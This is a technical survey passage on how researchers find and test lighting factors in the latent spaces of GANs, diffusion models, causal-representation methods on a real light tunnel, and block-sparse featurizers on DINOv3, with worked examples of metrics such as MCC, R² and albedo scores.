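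Zhu and colleagues report that their lighting-aware training improved object recognition in ordinary photographs. That is a reason to use the method, but it doesn't show that the joint part contains shadows. One could test this by trying to predict shadow outlines from each part separately. If the joint part works as intended, predictions from it should be more accurate than those from the lighting part or the content part alone.

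## Lighting directions in face and scene generators

The pairs, comparisons and labels in the previous section influenced a model during training. Researchers can also search for lighting in the latent space of an image generator already trained on ordinary photographs. Most of these generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), like InfoGAN but much larger. Their training photographs usually have no record of the light sources, so anyone who calls a latent direction "lighting" needs a substitute for ground truth, often another trained network.

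### Finding directions after training

A direction n has one number for each latent component, so a traversal along it can change several components at once. The goal is to find directions whose traversals have a clear meaning.

StyleGAN, a widely used generator, turns its random input into 512 numbers, w, which control every layer of the network. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) computed w for a million random inputs and ran PCA on them. BigGAN, another generator, has no w, so they ran PCA on the activations of an early layer and used regression to find the input directions that produce each component.

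On faces, one StyleGAN PCA component changed the lighting together with age and hairstyle. Applying it only to layers 5 to 17 changed the lighting more cleanly, since the early layers mostly control shape and pose. The usable lighting control is therefore the component plus a range of layers that a person picked by looking at the images.

Härkönen and colleagues also found that any two components shared at most 0.3 bits of information, while each had an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits. Yet one of these nearly independent components mixed head rotation with gender. The components were close to Gaussian, so PCA would make them nearly independent whatever they represented.

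In *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, Shen and Zhou (2020) introduced SeFa, a method that needs no sample images and uses only the weights A and b of the generator's first step, y = Az + b. Moving z a distance α along a unit vector n adds αAn to y, whatever the value of z. SeFa selects the directions n that make ‖An‖² as large as possible, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. For example, if the rows of A are (2, 1) and (1, 2), SeFa ranks (1, 1)/√2 above (1, −1)/√2, because moving one unit along the first changes y by 3 and moving one unit along the second changes it by 1.

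Like PCA, SeFa ranks directions by the size of their effect. It did not find a direction for glasses, and Shen and Zhou say this is because glasses are not a large variation. It could miss a faint shadow for the same reason.

### Naming directions by eye

Both teams built an interface with sliders so that users could watch the image change and name the direction. The practice has continued with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing random noise in steps. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that unsupervised searches in these models still rely on manual inspection. In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to select the meaningful traversals. This saves labour, but the selection is still based only on the same images.

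A name chosen from a few traversals may not fit the others. Härkönen and colleagues found that a direction that made images bluer could mean winter for some categories of image and night for others. Viewers can also miss side effects, so Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 faces along each direction and scored the results with a trained predictor. The "gender" direction raised the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. The "glasses" direction had exactly the same values, so one direction was apparently given both names. A method trained with labels found a gender direction that raised the age score by only 0.20.

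SeFa also found a direction for brightness. Shen and Zhou present this as an advantage over methods that need a predictor for each attribute, because brightness predictors are hard to obtain. But without a predictor they could not score the direction, so the evidence for its name is a few pictures in which a viewer can't tell a dimmer lamp from darker skin.

### Changing the shading and keeping the surface

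Bhattad, Soole and Forsyth (2024), in *StyLitGAN*, built the distinction between light and surface into the search itself. They split each generated image into three parts:

image = albedo × shading + gloss

Albedo is the colour of the surface (the reflectance in the shading rule), shading is the effect of the light on it, and gloss covers shiny highlights. Relighting a room should change the shading but not the albedo.

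The network that makes the split builds on a method from *Intrinsic Image Decomposition Using Paradigms* (Forsyth and Rock, 2020). Forsyth and Rock trained their network on artificial albedo and shading patterns, without the true albedo of any scene.

The search leaves StyleGAN unchanged. It starts with 16 random directions, applies them to 2,000 generated images, and adjusts the directions to reduce several penalties. One penalty grows when the albedo changes. Another grows when a classifier cannot identify which direction produced an image, and this penalty keeps the search from making changes too small to see. A third discourages overexposed and underexposed pixels.

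A further penalty, −log det N, keeps the 16 kinds of lighting different. Each entry of the matrix N is the inner product of two coarse shading maps. In the two-cheek example, with the maps scaled to length one, left and right lighting give (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the determinant is 1 and the penalty is 0. Frontal lighting, (0.71, 0.71), and right lighting give a determinant of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69. Two maps with the same pattern at different strengths give a determinant of 0 and an infinite penalty. The search therefore avoids pairs of directions that differ only in the strength of the light, so it is badly suited to separating lamp strength from lamp position.

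Bhattad and colleagues ran the search with 25 combinations of decomposition and settings. They discarded combinations that did worse than another on both albedo change and variety of lighting, then kept the ten remaining combinations with the least albedo change. These ten gave 160 directions, and they removed 52 that barely changed the image or gave flat shading. They then added directions one at a time, favouring variety and penalising albedo change, until they had 16.

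One of the final directions switches on an orange bedside lamp in bedrooms, and another strengthens the light from the window. The effects are consistent from room to room. The pictures change smoothly along each direction, but this is weak evidence, as the averaging decoder in kernel PCA showed. One published series runs from a well-lit room with the bedside lamp off to a room with weak outside light and the lamp on. The result is a believable evening scene, but the direction changes two light sources at once, so it does not correspond to a single physical factor.

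Earlier, Yang, Shen and Zhou had used labels to find directions for indoor and natural lighting. Bhattad and colleagues report that this method also changed colours or albedo. They retrained another method, GAN-control, on bedrooms, and its lighting changes rearranged the whole room. They suspect that the network that estimates lighting in GAN-control's training is easy to fool. For example, if the generator cannot darken the left of a room by changing the light, it can darken the surfaces there instead.

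### What the albedo score can detect

The comparison with these earlier methods gave StyLitGAN an advantage because it used the same score of albedo change that Bhattad and colleagues had used to select their directions. But the score does not use the decomposition network, so it is a partly independent check on the search.

The method compares patches of 8 by 8 pixels around 100 points, before and after an edit. Light can vary across a patch, so the method multiplies each version by the linear brightness ramp that makes the two match best. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity after this adjustment, so 0 is a perfect match. The method assumes that the light changes in intensity but not in colour.

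The table gives the results of these choices for a plain grey wall. "Orange" means multiplying the red, green and blue values by 1, 0.7 and 0.4.

| Change to the wall | True change in albedo | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp at half strength | No | 0 |
| Paint that reflects half as much | Yes | 0 |
| Orange lamp | No | 0.06 |
| Orange paint | Yes | 0.06 |

In both cases, the score is the same whether the lamp or the paint changed. It would miss an edit that darkened a person's skin evenly, except in patches that also contain something else, such as hair. It would also count StyLitGAN's orange bedside lamp as a change of albedo. It works best for changes in pattern, such as new wallpaper or a moved chair.

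Bhattad and colleagues also report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of a reference set. Adding relit images raised the FID from 5.01 to 14.23 for bedrooms and from 5.02 to 37.87 for faces. They consider this strong evidence that the method extends the range of images StyleGAN can produce. But unrealistic faces or recoloured skin would also raise the FID, and the team judged realism by eye.

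A test on a separate task is more convincing. A network that estimates which way each surface faces should give the same estimates under any light, but an existing network's estimates varied when real rooms were photographed under 25 lightings. Further training on StyLitGAN's relit rooms reduced this variation about as much as training on real photographs of rooms under many lights. The edits therefore seem to resemble real changes of light in ways that matter for this task. StyLitGAN can also search for directions that recolour surfaces and keep the shading. Training on images edited along those directions would show whether a change of appearance other than lighting helps as much.

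### When the checking tool is a trained model

Bhattad and colleagues compared three forms of the decomposition, and two of them produced directions that changed albedo substantially. The result therefore depends heavily on the network that separates surface from light.

A search also tends to exploit that network's mistakes. If the network treats a gradual change of paint as shading, the search can repaint a wall gradually without penalty. Checking the result with the same network would then show no change in albedo. A decomposition network trained differently is a better check because it is less likely to make the same mistakes.

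Even an independent network needs testing. The usual score for albedo compares a network's output with people's judgements of which of two points has the darker surface. Forsyth and Rock found that this score varies too much for small differences between methods to be reliable. *Measured Albedo in the Wild* (2023), which provides measured albedo for 888 images of indoor scenes, argues that researchers have improved the score at the expense of the albedo's intensity, colour and texture.

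Another check is to change the light on a scene and see whether the estimated albedo stays the same. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) uses such image series to show that its albedo estimates are more stable than those of a competing method, whose colours change with the light. Stability alone does not show that the estimates are correct, however, because a network that returned the same grey for every image would be perfectly stable.

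*VISAGE* (2026), a method for generating the surface appearance of 3D heads, reports both the stability and the accuracy of its albedo estimates. Its test renders heads in ten known lighting environments and measures colour differences on a scale where 1 is barely visible. Across the environments, the colour of the face varied by 11.06 in the images but by only 1.53 in the estimated albedo. The error against the true albedo was 3.35 for the face and 6.62 for hair, so the estimates were more stable than accurate. Strong cast shadows and coloured light sometimes ended up in the estimated albedo, and these are the cases in which a test of lighting directions most needs reliable albedo estimates.

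Given these figures, one could calibrate the test before judging an edit by running the decomposition network on photographs in which only the lighting changed, such as the Yale faces, and recording how much the estimated albedo changes. If an edit changes the estimate no more than that, it gives no evidence that the surface changed. One would also need photographs in which only the surface changed, for example with make-up, to check whether the network detects such changes.

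### Directions from a 3D face model

For faces, a three-dimensional model can supply names for the directions. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Linear-Encoded Facial Semantics*, used a reconstruction network that learns without labels to split a face image into viewpoint, lighting, albedo and depth. They generated many pairs of faces with StyleGAN and recorded the difference between the latent codes in each pair, ΔW, and the difference in one reconstructed quantity, ΔY. Linear regression then gives the direction v that best predicts one from the other:

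minimise ‖ΔY − ΔW v‖²

If ΔY is the change in the lamp's sideways position, v is the direction that moves the lamp sideways. The reconstruction uses separate numbers for the light's colour strengths and its direction, so each has its own v. The directions' names come from the reconstruction's built-in model of a lit face, so nobody has to guess them from pictures.

To look for unwanted effects, Zheng and colleagues measured head pose with a separate landmark detector and correlated it with each face's position along each direction:

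| Direction | Correlation with up-down pose | Correlation with left-right pose |
|---|---|---|
| Up-down pose | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Left-right pose | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Light moving sideways | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Light moving up or down | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Each light direction is linked to the matching head movement, but the link is weak, since a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to about 5 percent of the variance in left-right pose. Zheng and colleagues attribute the link to viewpoint and light being aligned in real photographs. Their table does not cover identity or expression. They found no accurate way to estimate the true lighting, so they could measure the side effect on pose but not whether the lighting directions moved the light correctly.

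### Building the lighting in

*Disentangled and Controllable Face Image Generation via 3D Imitative-Contrastive Learning* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trains a new generator, DiscoFaceGAN, with separate inputs for identity, expression, pose and lighting. For each set of inputs, a conventional 3D face model renders a simple face, and training rewards the generator for matching it. A reconstruction network estimates the lighting in the generated face as spherical harmonic weights, which must match the weights used for the rendering.

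The rendered face has no hair or background, so training the generator to imitate it does not prevent either from changing with the light. Deng and colleagues therefore also generated pairs of faces from inputs that differed only in lighting, and penalised differences in hair outline, facial landmarks and the features that a face recognition network uses to identify people.

Their score compares how much the intended property varies with how much the others vary. They generated 1,000 groups of ten images, changing only one input within each group, and re-estimated every property. Each variance σ is relative to the variance of the same property in real photographs. For lighting, the score is

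(σ lighting / σ identity) × (σ lighting / σ expression) × (σ lighting / σ pose)

The score for lighting was 0.87 without the additional training, 40.4 with imitation, and 489 with both imitation and paired comparisons. The score is the product of three ratios, so at 489 lighting varied, on geometric average, about 7.9 times as much as each other property. Like an averaged MIG, the product can hide a low value. Ratios of 50, 50 and 0.2 would give a similar score, although one of the other properties would vary five times as much as lighting.

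The reconstruction network and the recognition network that measures identity were both used in training as well as scoring. A high score therefore shows that the generator's images fit these networks' measurements, including any errors in them. When Deng and colleagues added the paired comparisons, the identity score fell from 13.4 to 7.85, and they attributed the drop to one such error, a slight instability in the reconstructions when identity changes. Zheng and colleagues' test is a better model because it used a separate pose detector, though it measured fewer properties.

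### A shadow test for diffusion models

Lighting directions in diffusion models have the same measurement problem. In *Training-Free Light-Guided Text-to-Image Diffusion Model via Initial Noise Manipulation*, Morita, Frolov and colleagues (2026) scaled the four channels of Stable Diffusion XL's initial noise one at a time and looked at the resulting images. Scaling channel 1 changed the overall brightness and the apparent direction of the light, while scaling the other channels mainly affected colour.

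To place a light, they multiply channel 1 by 1 + m, where m falls from 1 at the chosen position to 0 at a set distance. The user controls the light's direction by choosing where in the picture to strengthen the channel, so the channel itself is not a direction component.

They tested this on images of cats and dogs with a shadow detector, counting a result as correct if the shadow fell on the side away from the requested light:

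| Method | Cats, light from left / right | Dogs, light from left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Light direction in the text prompt | 52.8% / 52.9% | 51.9% / 52.3% |
| Scaling channel 1 | 79.0% / 77.3% | 77.3% / 76.7% |

The prompt did barely better than chance, so the channel controls something that the detector responds to. But the detector is also a trained network, and it might wrongly label a darker side of the picture as a shadow. Darkening one side of finished images and running the detector again would test this.

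The side effect was clearer, with animals tending to turn towards the light even when a second control fixed their outlines. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar link between light and pose in faces. In both cases, someone trying to move only the light would also change the subject's pose.

In *PractiLight*, Erel, Dabral and colleagues (2025) tested which layers carry lighting instead of naming them by eye. They used 100 pairs of images that differed only in lighting, and copied activations from one image of each pair into the generation of the other. Copying from the self-attention layers, which relate distant parts of a picture, brought the result closest to the target image. Because each pair differs only in lighting, this is good evidence of where lighting information is. The test does not identify a component for brightness or direction, and they relied on people's preferences to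 judge the finished relighting.

### Captures under controlled lamps

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *HeadLighter* that methods without real lighting data have to make strong assumptions, which limit the light they can handle. One example is FaceLit, an unsupervised method for generating relightable 3D faces. Wang and colleagues report that it struggles under extreme lighting and often produces unrealistic artefacts. It also assumes white light, so it cannot handle coloured light. An orange patch could be orange skin or orange light, and assuming white light removes this ambiguity, but it also means that the colour of a real orange lamp is wrongly attributed to the skin.

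Wang and colleagues photographed 56 people on a rig with 46 lamps and 28 cameras, under 95 lighting set-ups. Their generator, HeadLighter, has one branch for shape and albedo and another for how the surface responds to light. The user enters each lamp's direction, strength and colour as separate numbers, so the generator has no latent lighting component to interpret.

For ten people left out of training, they also relit evenly lit faces from the side and side-lit faces evenly, then compared each result with a real photograph taken in that lighting. HeadLighter reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.06 decibels, and the best of the three other methods, NFL, reached 24.60. The gap of 2.46 decibels corresponds to a squared pixel error about 43 percent lower for HeadLighter.

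The test favours HeadLighter somewhat, because the test photographs came from the same rig as its training photographs. The rig used only white lamps, so Wang and colleagues could judge results under coloured light only by looking at the images. They also compared HeadLighter with FaceLit only visually. HeadLighter still depends partly on the assumptions it was meant to replace, because its albedo branch was trained on 10,000 albedo images estimated by NFL, which assumes white light and symmetrical faces.

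## A real light tunnel with known settings

Checking a latent lighting component against real lamps requires photographs with recorded settings and a model that, unlike HeadLighter, has to discover those settings itself. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) ran such a test with a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. None of the three methods they tried recovered all the settings from the real images.

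### Two ways to dim a picture

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) introduced the tunnel in *The Causal Chambers* to test algorithms on real data with known causes. The tunnel's lamp has red, green and blue LEDs, each with a level from 0 to 255. Its light passes through two linear polarisers, filters that pass only light vibrating along one axis. Motors can rotate each polariser. The three LED levels and the two polariser angles, θ₁ and θ₂, are the five settings a method should recover. Sensors measure the light before, between and after the polarisers, the current the lamp draws, and the position of each polariser.

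Malus's law gives the share of light that gets through both polarisers:

share = cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

| Lamp level | Angle between the polarisers | Light reaching the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0° | 200 |
| 100 | 0° | 100 |
| 200 | 45° | 100 |
| 200 | 60° | 50 |

Halving the lamp level dims the picture as much as turning one polariser by 45 degrees. A component that followed brightness would respond to both changes, much as a brightness component for faces responds both to a weaker lamp and to one that has moved aside. The experiment can therefore test whether a method separates lamp strength from another cause of dimming, which the Yale photographs can't. It can't test light direction, because the tunnel's lamp stays in place.

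Colour helps to tell whether the light is dimmer because the polarisers were turned or because the LEDs were dimmed. Even crossed polarisers leak a little light, and the leak differs between colours. If P is the share of a colour that passes when the polarisers are parallel and C the share when they are crossed, the share at other angles is (P − C)cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + C. Suppose P is 1 for both red and blue, and C is 0.01 for red and 0.04 for blue. At 45 degrees, the red and blue shares are almost equal (0.51 and 0.52). At 80 degrees they are 0.04 and 0.07, so a white lamp looks distinctly blue, whereas dimming all the LEDs together would have left it white.

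This clue is not enough by itself, because a bluish lamp behind parallel polarisers could send the same light to the camera. Telling such cases apart requires finer detail, such as the ring that light reflected from the polariser frames forms around the centre of the image. If less of that light passes through both polarisers, turning one changes the balance between the ring and the centre, while dimming the lamp does not. Fine detail is also needed to recover the individual angles, since Malus's law depends only on their difference. Polarisers at 20 and 50 degrees pass the same 75 percent as polarisers at 40 and 70. Gamella and colleagues state that different settings always produce different images, so the images contain enough information to distinguish the settings, but some of it is faint.

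### Help that the face models did not have

The three methods belong to causal representation learning, which looks for hidden factors that may influence one another and for the causal links between them. If the green level tends to follow the red level, for example, a model should find both levels and an arrow from red to green. As the identifiability proofs would lead one to expect, these methods need more than a pile of images:

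| Method | Data | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 60,000 images in six sets, five of them with one setting shifted | The set each image belongs to |
| Multiview | 60,000 images with sensor readings | Which readings go with which image, and which components different views should share |
| CITRIS | A sequence of 100,000 images | Which setting, if any, the computer overrode at each step |

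This is closer to the pairs and comparisons that researchers added to the Yale faces than to kernel PCA on pixels alone, so a failure here happens despite the extra information.

Gamella and colleagues issued a corrected version of the paper after its first publication, and the scores below come from that version.

### The contrastive method and its correlation score

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, learns by comparing the ordinary images with the sets in which one setting has shifted. Its score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, one pairs each setting with a different component, picks the pairing with the highest total, and averages the sizes of the correlations:

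MCC = max over pairings of (1/d) Σ |corr(setting j, its component)|

Here d is the number of settings. Suppose component 1 correlates at 0.9 with the lamp level and 0.2 with a polariser angle, and component 2 correlates at −0.3 and 0.6 with them, respectively. Pairing component 1 with the lamp and component 2 with the angle gives (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The opposite pairing gives 0.25, so the MCC is 0.75.

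Over five random starts, the contrastive method had an average MCC of 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on simulated ones. It also made more mistakes about the causal links on real images, averaging 7.6 compared with 2.0 on simulated ones (a reversed arrow counts as two). Tuning did not close the gap, as the average MCC on real images stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of training settings.

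An MCC of 0.891 doesn't establish that the model recovered both polariser angles. With five independent settings and equally variable angles, a model could recover the three lamp levels perfectly but store only the difference between the angles, in two copies. That difference has a correlation of 0.71 with each angle, so the MCC would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.71 + 0.71)/5 = 0.88. The settings in the experiment were not independent, so the example shows only that a high average can coexist with a failure on the polarisers. The five separate correlations would show whether that happened here.

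### Lamp colour without the polariser angles

The multiview method, by Yao, Xu and colleagues, looks for what two kinds of measurement share. The image depends on all five settings. The lamp's current and the readings from the first two light sensors depend only on the lamp levels, and each angle sensor depends only on its own polariser. Comparing the image with the current and light readings should therefore isolate the lamp levels, and comparing it with an angle sensor should isolate that polariser's angle.

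The score is again R², here for predicting each tunnel setting from the shared components. The table shows results for one typical choice of training settings. Bold marks the tunnel settings that each pair of views shares.

| Image compared with | Red | Green | Blue | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and light sensors | **0.80** | **0.71** | **0.88** | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| First angle sensor | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 | **0.30** | 0.08 |
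| Second angle sensor | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | **0.48** |

The first row is a partial success, because the shared components predict all three lamp levels fairly well. The other two rows are failures, even though an angle sensor's reading is nearly linear in the angle. Each score averages the results for the two views' encoders, so 0.48 could mean that both encoders are mediocre, or that the sensor's encoder is nearly perfect and the image's encoder has learned almost nothing about the angle. Gamella and colleagues suspect the image encoder is at fault, which could be tested by scoring each encoder separately.

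The 0.64 for θ₂ in the first row looks like a leak, but it may not be one. The settings were causally linked, so a component that stores only lamp levels can still predict an angle. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, work out the size of this effect. If one factor equals a times another plus independent noise, a perfect record of the other factor predicts it with

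R² = a²V / (a²V + N)

where V is the variance of the other factor and N that of the noise. With a = 2 and both variances equal to 1, R² is 0.8. In one of their simulations, a component that recorded a single factor almost perfectly also predicted two others with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80.

Their alternative is to test whether a component still depends on a factor once all the other factors are known, and to count the results that differ from those expected if the method works. The good component averaged 0.12 wrong results. A copy they deliberately mixed with the other two factors averaged 2.00, although its R² for its own factor was still 0.94. Yao and colleagues also criticise MCC, but they overstate the case by saying that linear mixtures of two factors score a perfect 1. That happens only if the factors are almost perfectly correlated. Equal mixtures of two independent factors score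 0.71.

### CITRIS and the time series

For CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues, the settings changed over time. The red level and the first polariser wandered at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue exceeded red, and away from it otherwise. At about 70 percent of steps, the computer overrode one setting with a random value.

CITRIS assigns a group of components to each setting. To score the model, a small network learns to predict every setting from every group, which gives a table of R² values. For a perfect model, the table has ones on the diagonal, where each group predicts its own setting, and zeros elsewhere.

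| Images | Mean on the diagonal | Highest value off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.092 | 0.620 |
| Simulated | 0.120 | 0.636 |

The settings in the test images were random and independent of each other, so causal links between them can't explain the high values off the diagonal. CITRIS evidently stored a good deal of information about at least one setting outside the group meant for it.

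Gamella and colleagues tried other numbers of components, learning rates and batch sizes, and the diagonal mean never rose above 0.193. That best value came from the same listed settings as the 0.092 in the table, so some unlisted difference between the two sets of runs probably mattered. This fits their complaint that implementation details drastically affect some of these methods.

### What the two controls rule out

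A method might fail because the images don't contain the settings. To check this, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true settings. On 500 other images, it reached an R² of 0.976 for the data used with the first two methods and 0.914 for the CITRIS data. They also trained the multiview method's image encoder with labels, and it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993. At least for the multiview method, this rules out both missing information and an encoder too weak to extract it as explanations for failure.

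An unsupervised method may miss settings that a network trained with labels can predict, because training with labels teaches the network to use faint traces that it might otherwise miss. Even if the trained network scores well, it may not measure the lamp reliably under other conditions. In a related task in *The Causal Chambers*, a network trained to predict the lamp's colour from tunnel images became less accurate when the researchers changed the camera's settings or the distribution of colours and polariser angles.

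The other control is a simulator that receives the same five settings and produces images and sensor readings without noise. A small neural network trained on 108,900 separate tunnel images generates the simulated images, and formulas such as Malus's law generate the readings. If a method fails on both the real and simulated data, noise alone cannot explain the failure.

The real tunnel has several sources of noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera and sensors add errors, and the polariser angles change how strong the noise is relative to the light. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method is highly sensitive to such noise. That is plausible, but the simulator also smooths away some of the reflections from the polariser frames, so the real and simulated images differ in more than noise. Adding only realistic noise to the simulated images would isolate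 its effect.

### Failed assumptions and failed training

A bad score can come from a false assumption in the identifiability proof, which longer training won't fix. It can also come from training that never reached the best solution, in which case the theory may still be sound.

The evidence suggests that the contrastive method did worse in the tunnel because its code assumes that the same settings always produce exactly the same image. This holds in the simulator, where the method did fairly well, but not in the tunnel. The theory could extend to noise that is simply added to the image, but the tunnel's noise is different.

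CITRIS's failure looks more like a training problem. Its theory allows for noise, and removing the noise hardly changed the score. Gamella and colleagues suspect that one of its many parts failed and made the rest perform worse, but they did not find the cause. They suggest trying a simpler task with only the three lamp levels. They also skipped a step that the original researchers used to select the best model, because it requires the true settings, but they saw no sign in checks during training that this caused the poor score.

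The multiview method did about as badly on simulated data. Its image encoder can learn the angles from labels, so the most likely explanation is that without labels the encoder learned the lamp colours instead, which are much easier to see.

A cleaner way to identify a failed assumption is to repair it and train again. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, did this with rendered scenes. One of their methods, Sufficient Change, needs images from many different environments, and the original scenes had too few. When they rendered a scene with enough environments, its MCC clearly improved. Before that repair, the averages over three scenes, one of them showing refracted light, were:

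| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods without labels have a high R² and a much lower MCC. Their descriptions contain most of the information about the factors, but no single component matches a single factor well. (The contrastive and multiview methods promise only to recover groups of factors, so a low MCC does not count against their theory.)

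### How far the result reaches

Gamella and colleagues consider only a failure on the tunnel truly informative. A method that fails on such a simple, tightly controlled system will probably fail on messier ones, but success on the tunnel doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. They chose the three methods partly because working code was available, so the three are not a survey of the field. A computer program created the causal links between the settings, so the experiment tests assumptions about how settings turn into images, but not about how causes influence one another in nature.

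As of December 2026, no later method appears to have reported success on the benchmark. Researchers have used the tunnel for other tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the benchmark's data to predict a light sensor's reading from known lamp levels, and *CDFM* (2026) looks for causal links among variables that the tunnel measures directly. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) predicts the image from the settings. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) starts from tunnel images, but it uses labels to fit regressions on features from CLIP, a network already trained on captioned pictures.

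## Luminance and shadow features in DINOv3

The light tunnel methods had to learn their own representation of the images, but researchers can also look for lighting in a network that already represents images well. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this with DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels. The paper reports one group of components that tracks the sunlight reaching an object and another that tracks the cast shadow. The researchers rendered the test images themselves, so they could compare both groups with the true lighting.

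### Describing a network with single directions

The version of DINOv3 in this experiment divides an image into 196 patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers, called its activation. A single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore rewrites the activation x as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

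Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each z is the amount of that direction in the patch. For any one patch, nearly all the z values are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and λ sets the penalty for using more or larger values of z. Some versions instead allow a fixed number of nonzero values. Researchers then look at the patches where one z is large and name the direction after what they see.

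This works less well for a factor that traces a curve. Suppose a network stores a lamp's azimuth as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and an SAE can use only one direction at a time, in a positive amount. Eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart would reconstruct the circle with an average squared error of 5 percent. But each direction would respond to one eighth of the azimuths, so no single direction would represent the full range. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and found it in SAEs trained on language models and on artificial data.

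### Groups of directions

Fel and colleagues' alternative, the block-sparse featurizer, uses small groups of directions called blocks:

x = Σ z_g D_g + ε

The sum runs over the few active blocks. The rows of D_g are the directions in block g, z_g gives the amount of each, and ε is the residual. In the lighting experiment, each block had three perpendicular directions of length one. Fel and colleagues call this type of block Grassmannian. The method keeps the blocks with the largest norm, ‖z_g‖, and sets the rest to zero.

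The norm, or length, of the vector z_g measures how strongly the block responds to a patch. The internal coordinates, the individual numbers in z_g, locate the patch within the block. A block with two directions could represent the whole circle of azimuths exactly, with a norm of 1 for every azimuth and coordinates that give the angle.

The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because for any rotation Q

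z_g D_g = (z_g Qᵀ)(Q D_g)

Training does not determine the axes within a block, because it depends only on the block's norm and on what the block adds to the activation. If a patch has coordinates (3, 4), rotating the axes so that the first points at the patch changes the coordinates to (5, 0), but the norm is still 5 and the block adds the same thing. Fel and colleagues choose the axes after training by running PCA on the block's contributions, so the axes depend on which images they include. A lighting name for a whole block or its norm can be justified without settling the axes, but a name for one coordinate needs separate evidence.

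### Do single directions break factors into pieces?

Fel and colleagues tested block featurizers and a standard SAE on artificial activations with known factors. Each example was the sum of four factors from a set of 128, half of them straight segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. They matched each factor to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the factor's variance that block reproduced. For the SAE, they combined the best-fitting directions for each factor, up to the number of dimensions the factor occupied. The three types of block featurizer had an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for the SAE.

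These data follow the block equation exactly, so the test shows what blocks can do when their assumption holds. The evidence from DINOv3 itself is less direct. Blocks of two to four directions described its activations in the fewest bits, partly because listing active blocks takes fewer bits than listing active directions. Picking out one block from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, compared with about 32 for any three directions from 3,000.

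Two replies appeared within months. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test with Grassmannian blocks and also regrouped a trained SAE's directions by how they responded together. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, rebuilt the test and used separate data to choose the matching blocks. The table gives the average R² in each version.

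| Test | Standard SAE | SAE, regrouped | Grassmannian blocks | Other block types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | 0.53 | – | 0.93–0.97 (all types) | 0.93–0.97 (all types) |
| Jerpelea and Ananthram | 0.36 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.77 | – |
| Chang and Krutsylo | – | – | 0.87 | 0.93 and 0.97 |

Blocks beat single directions in both direct comparisons, but the type of block that Fel and colleagues used for lighting did worse in the replies. Regrouping also recovered much of what the SAE seemed to have lost. This agrees with the claim by Fel, Kowal and Byun in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that SAEs fragment a curved shape more than they lose it. When some factors tended to occur together, the R² for regrouping fell to between 0.41 and 0.59, while the R² for blocks stayed at 0.77. Bhalla and colleagues found that an SAE can capture a curved factor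 with one compact set of directions if the right number of directions is active.

Blocks can also split a factor. When a factor split in Jerpelea and Ananthram's test, it nearly always split between two blocks, which held almost perpendicular parts of it. This happened even when the factors occurred independently and there were as many blocks as factors.

### A sun moving around twelve objects

For the lighting test, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, in the 3D program Blender. They moved the sun through a range of azimuths at elevations from 15 to 90 degrees. They then ranked the blocks by how closely each block's contribution varied with the lighting across all twelve objects.

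At every elevation, the norm of one block followed the scene's luminance (the amount of sunlight reaching the object) as the azimuth changed. Another block followed the amount of cast shadow in the image. Both responded on all twelve objects, so neither is simply a detector for one shape. This is better evidence than a row of generated faces because Fel and colleagues compared the luminance block with the true values from the renderer.

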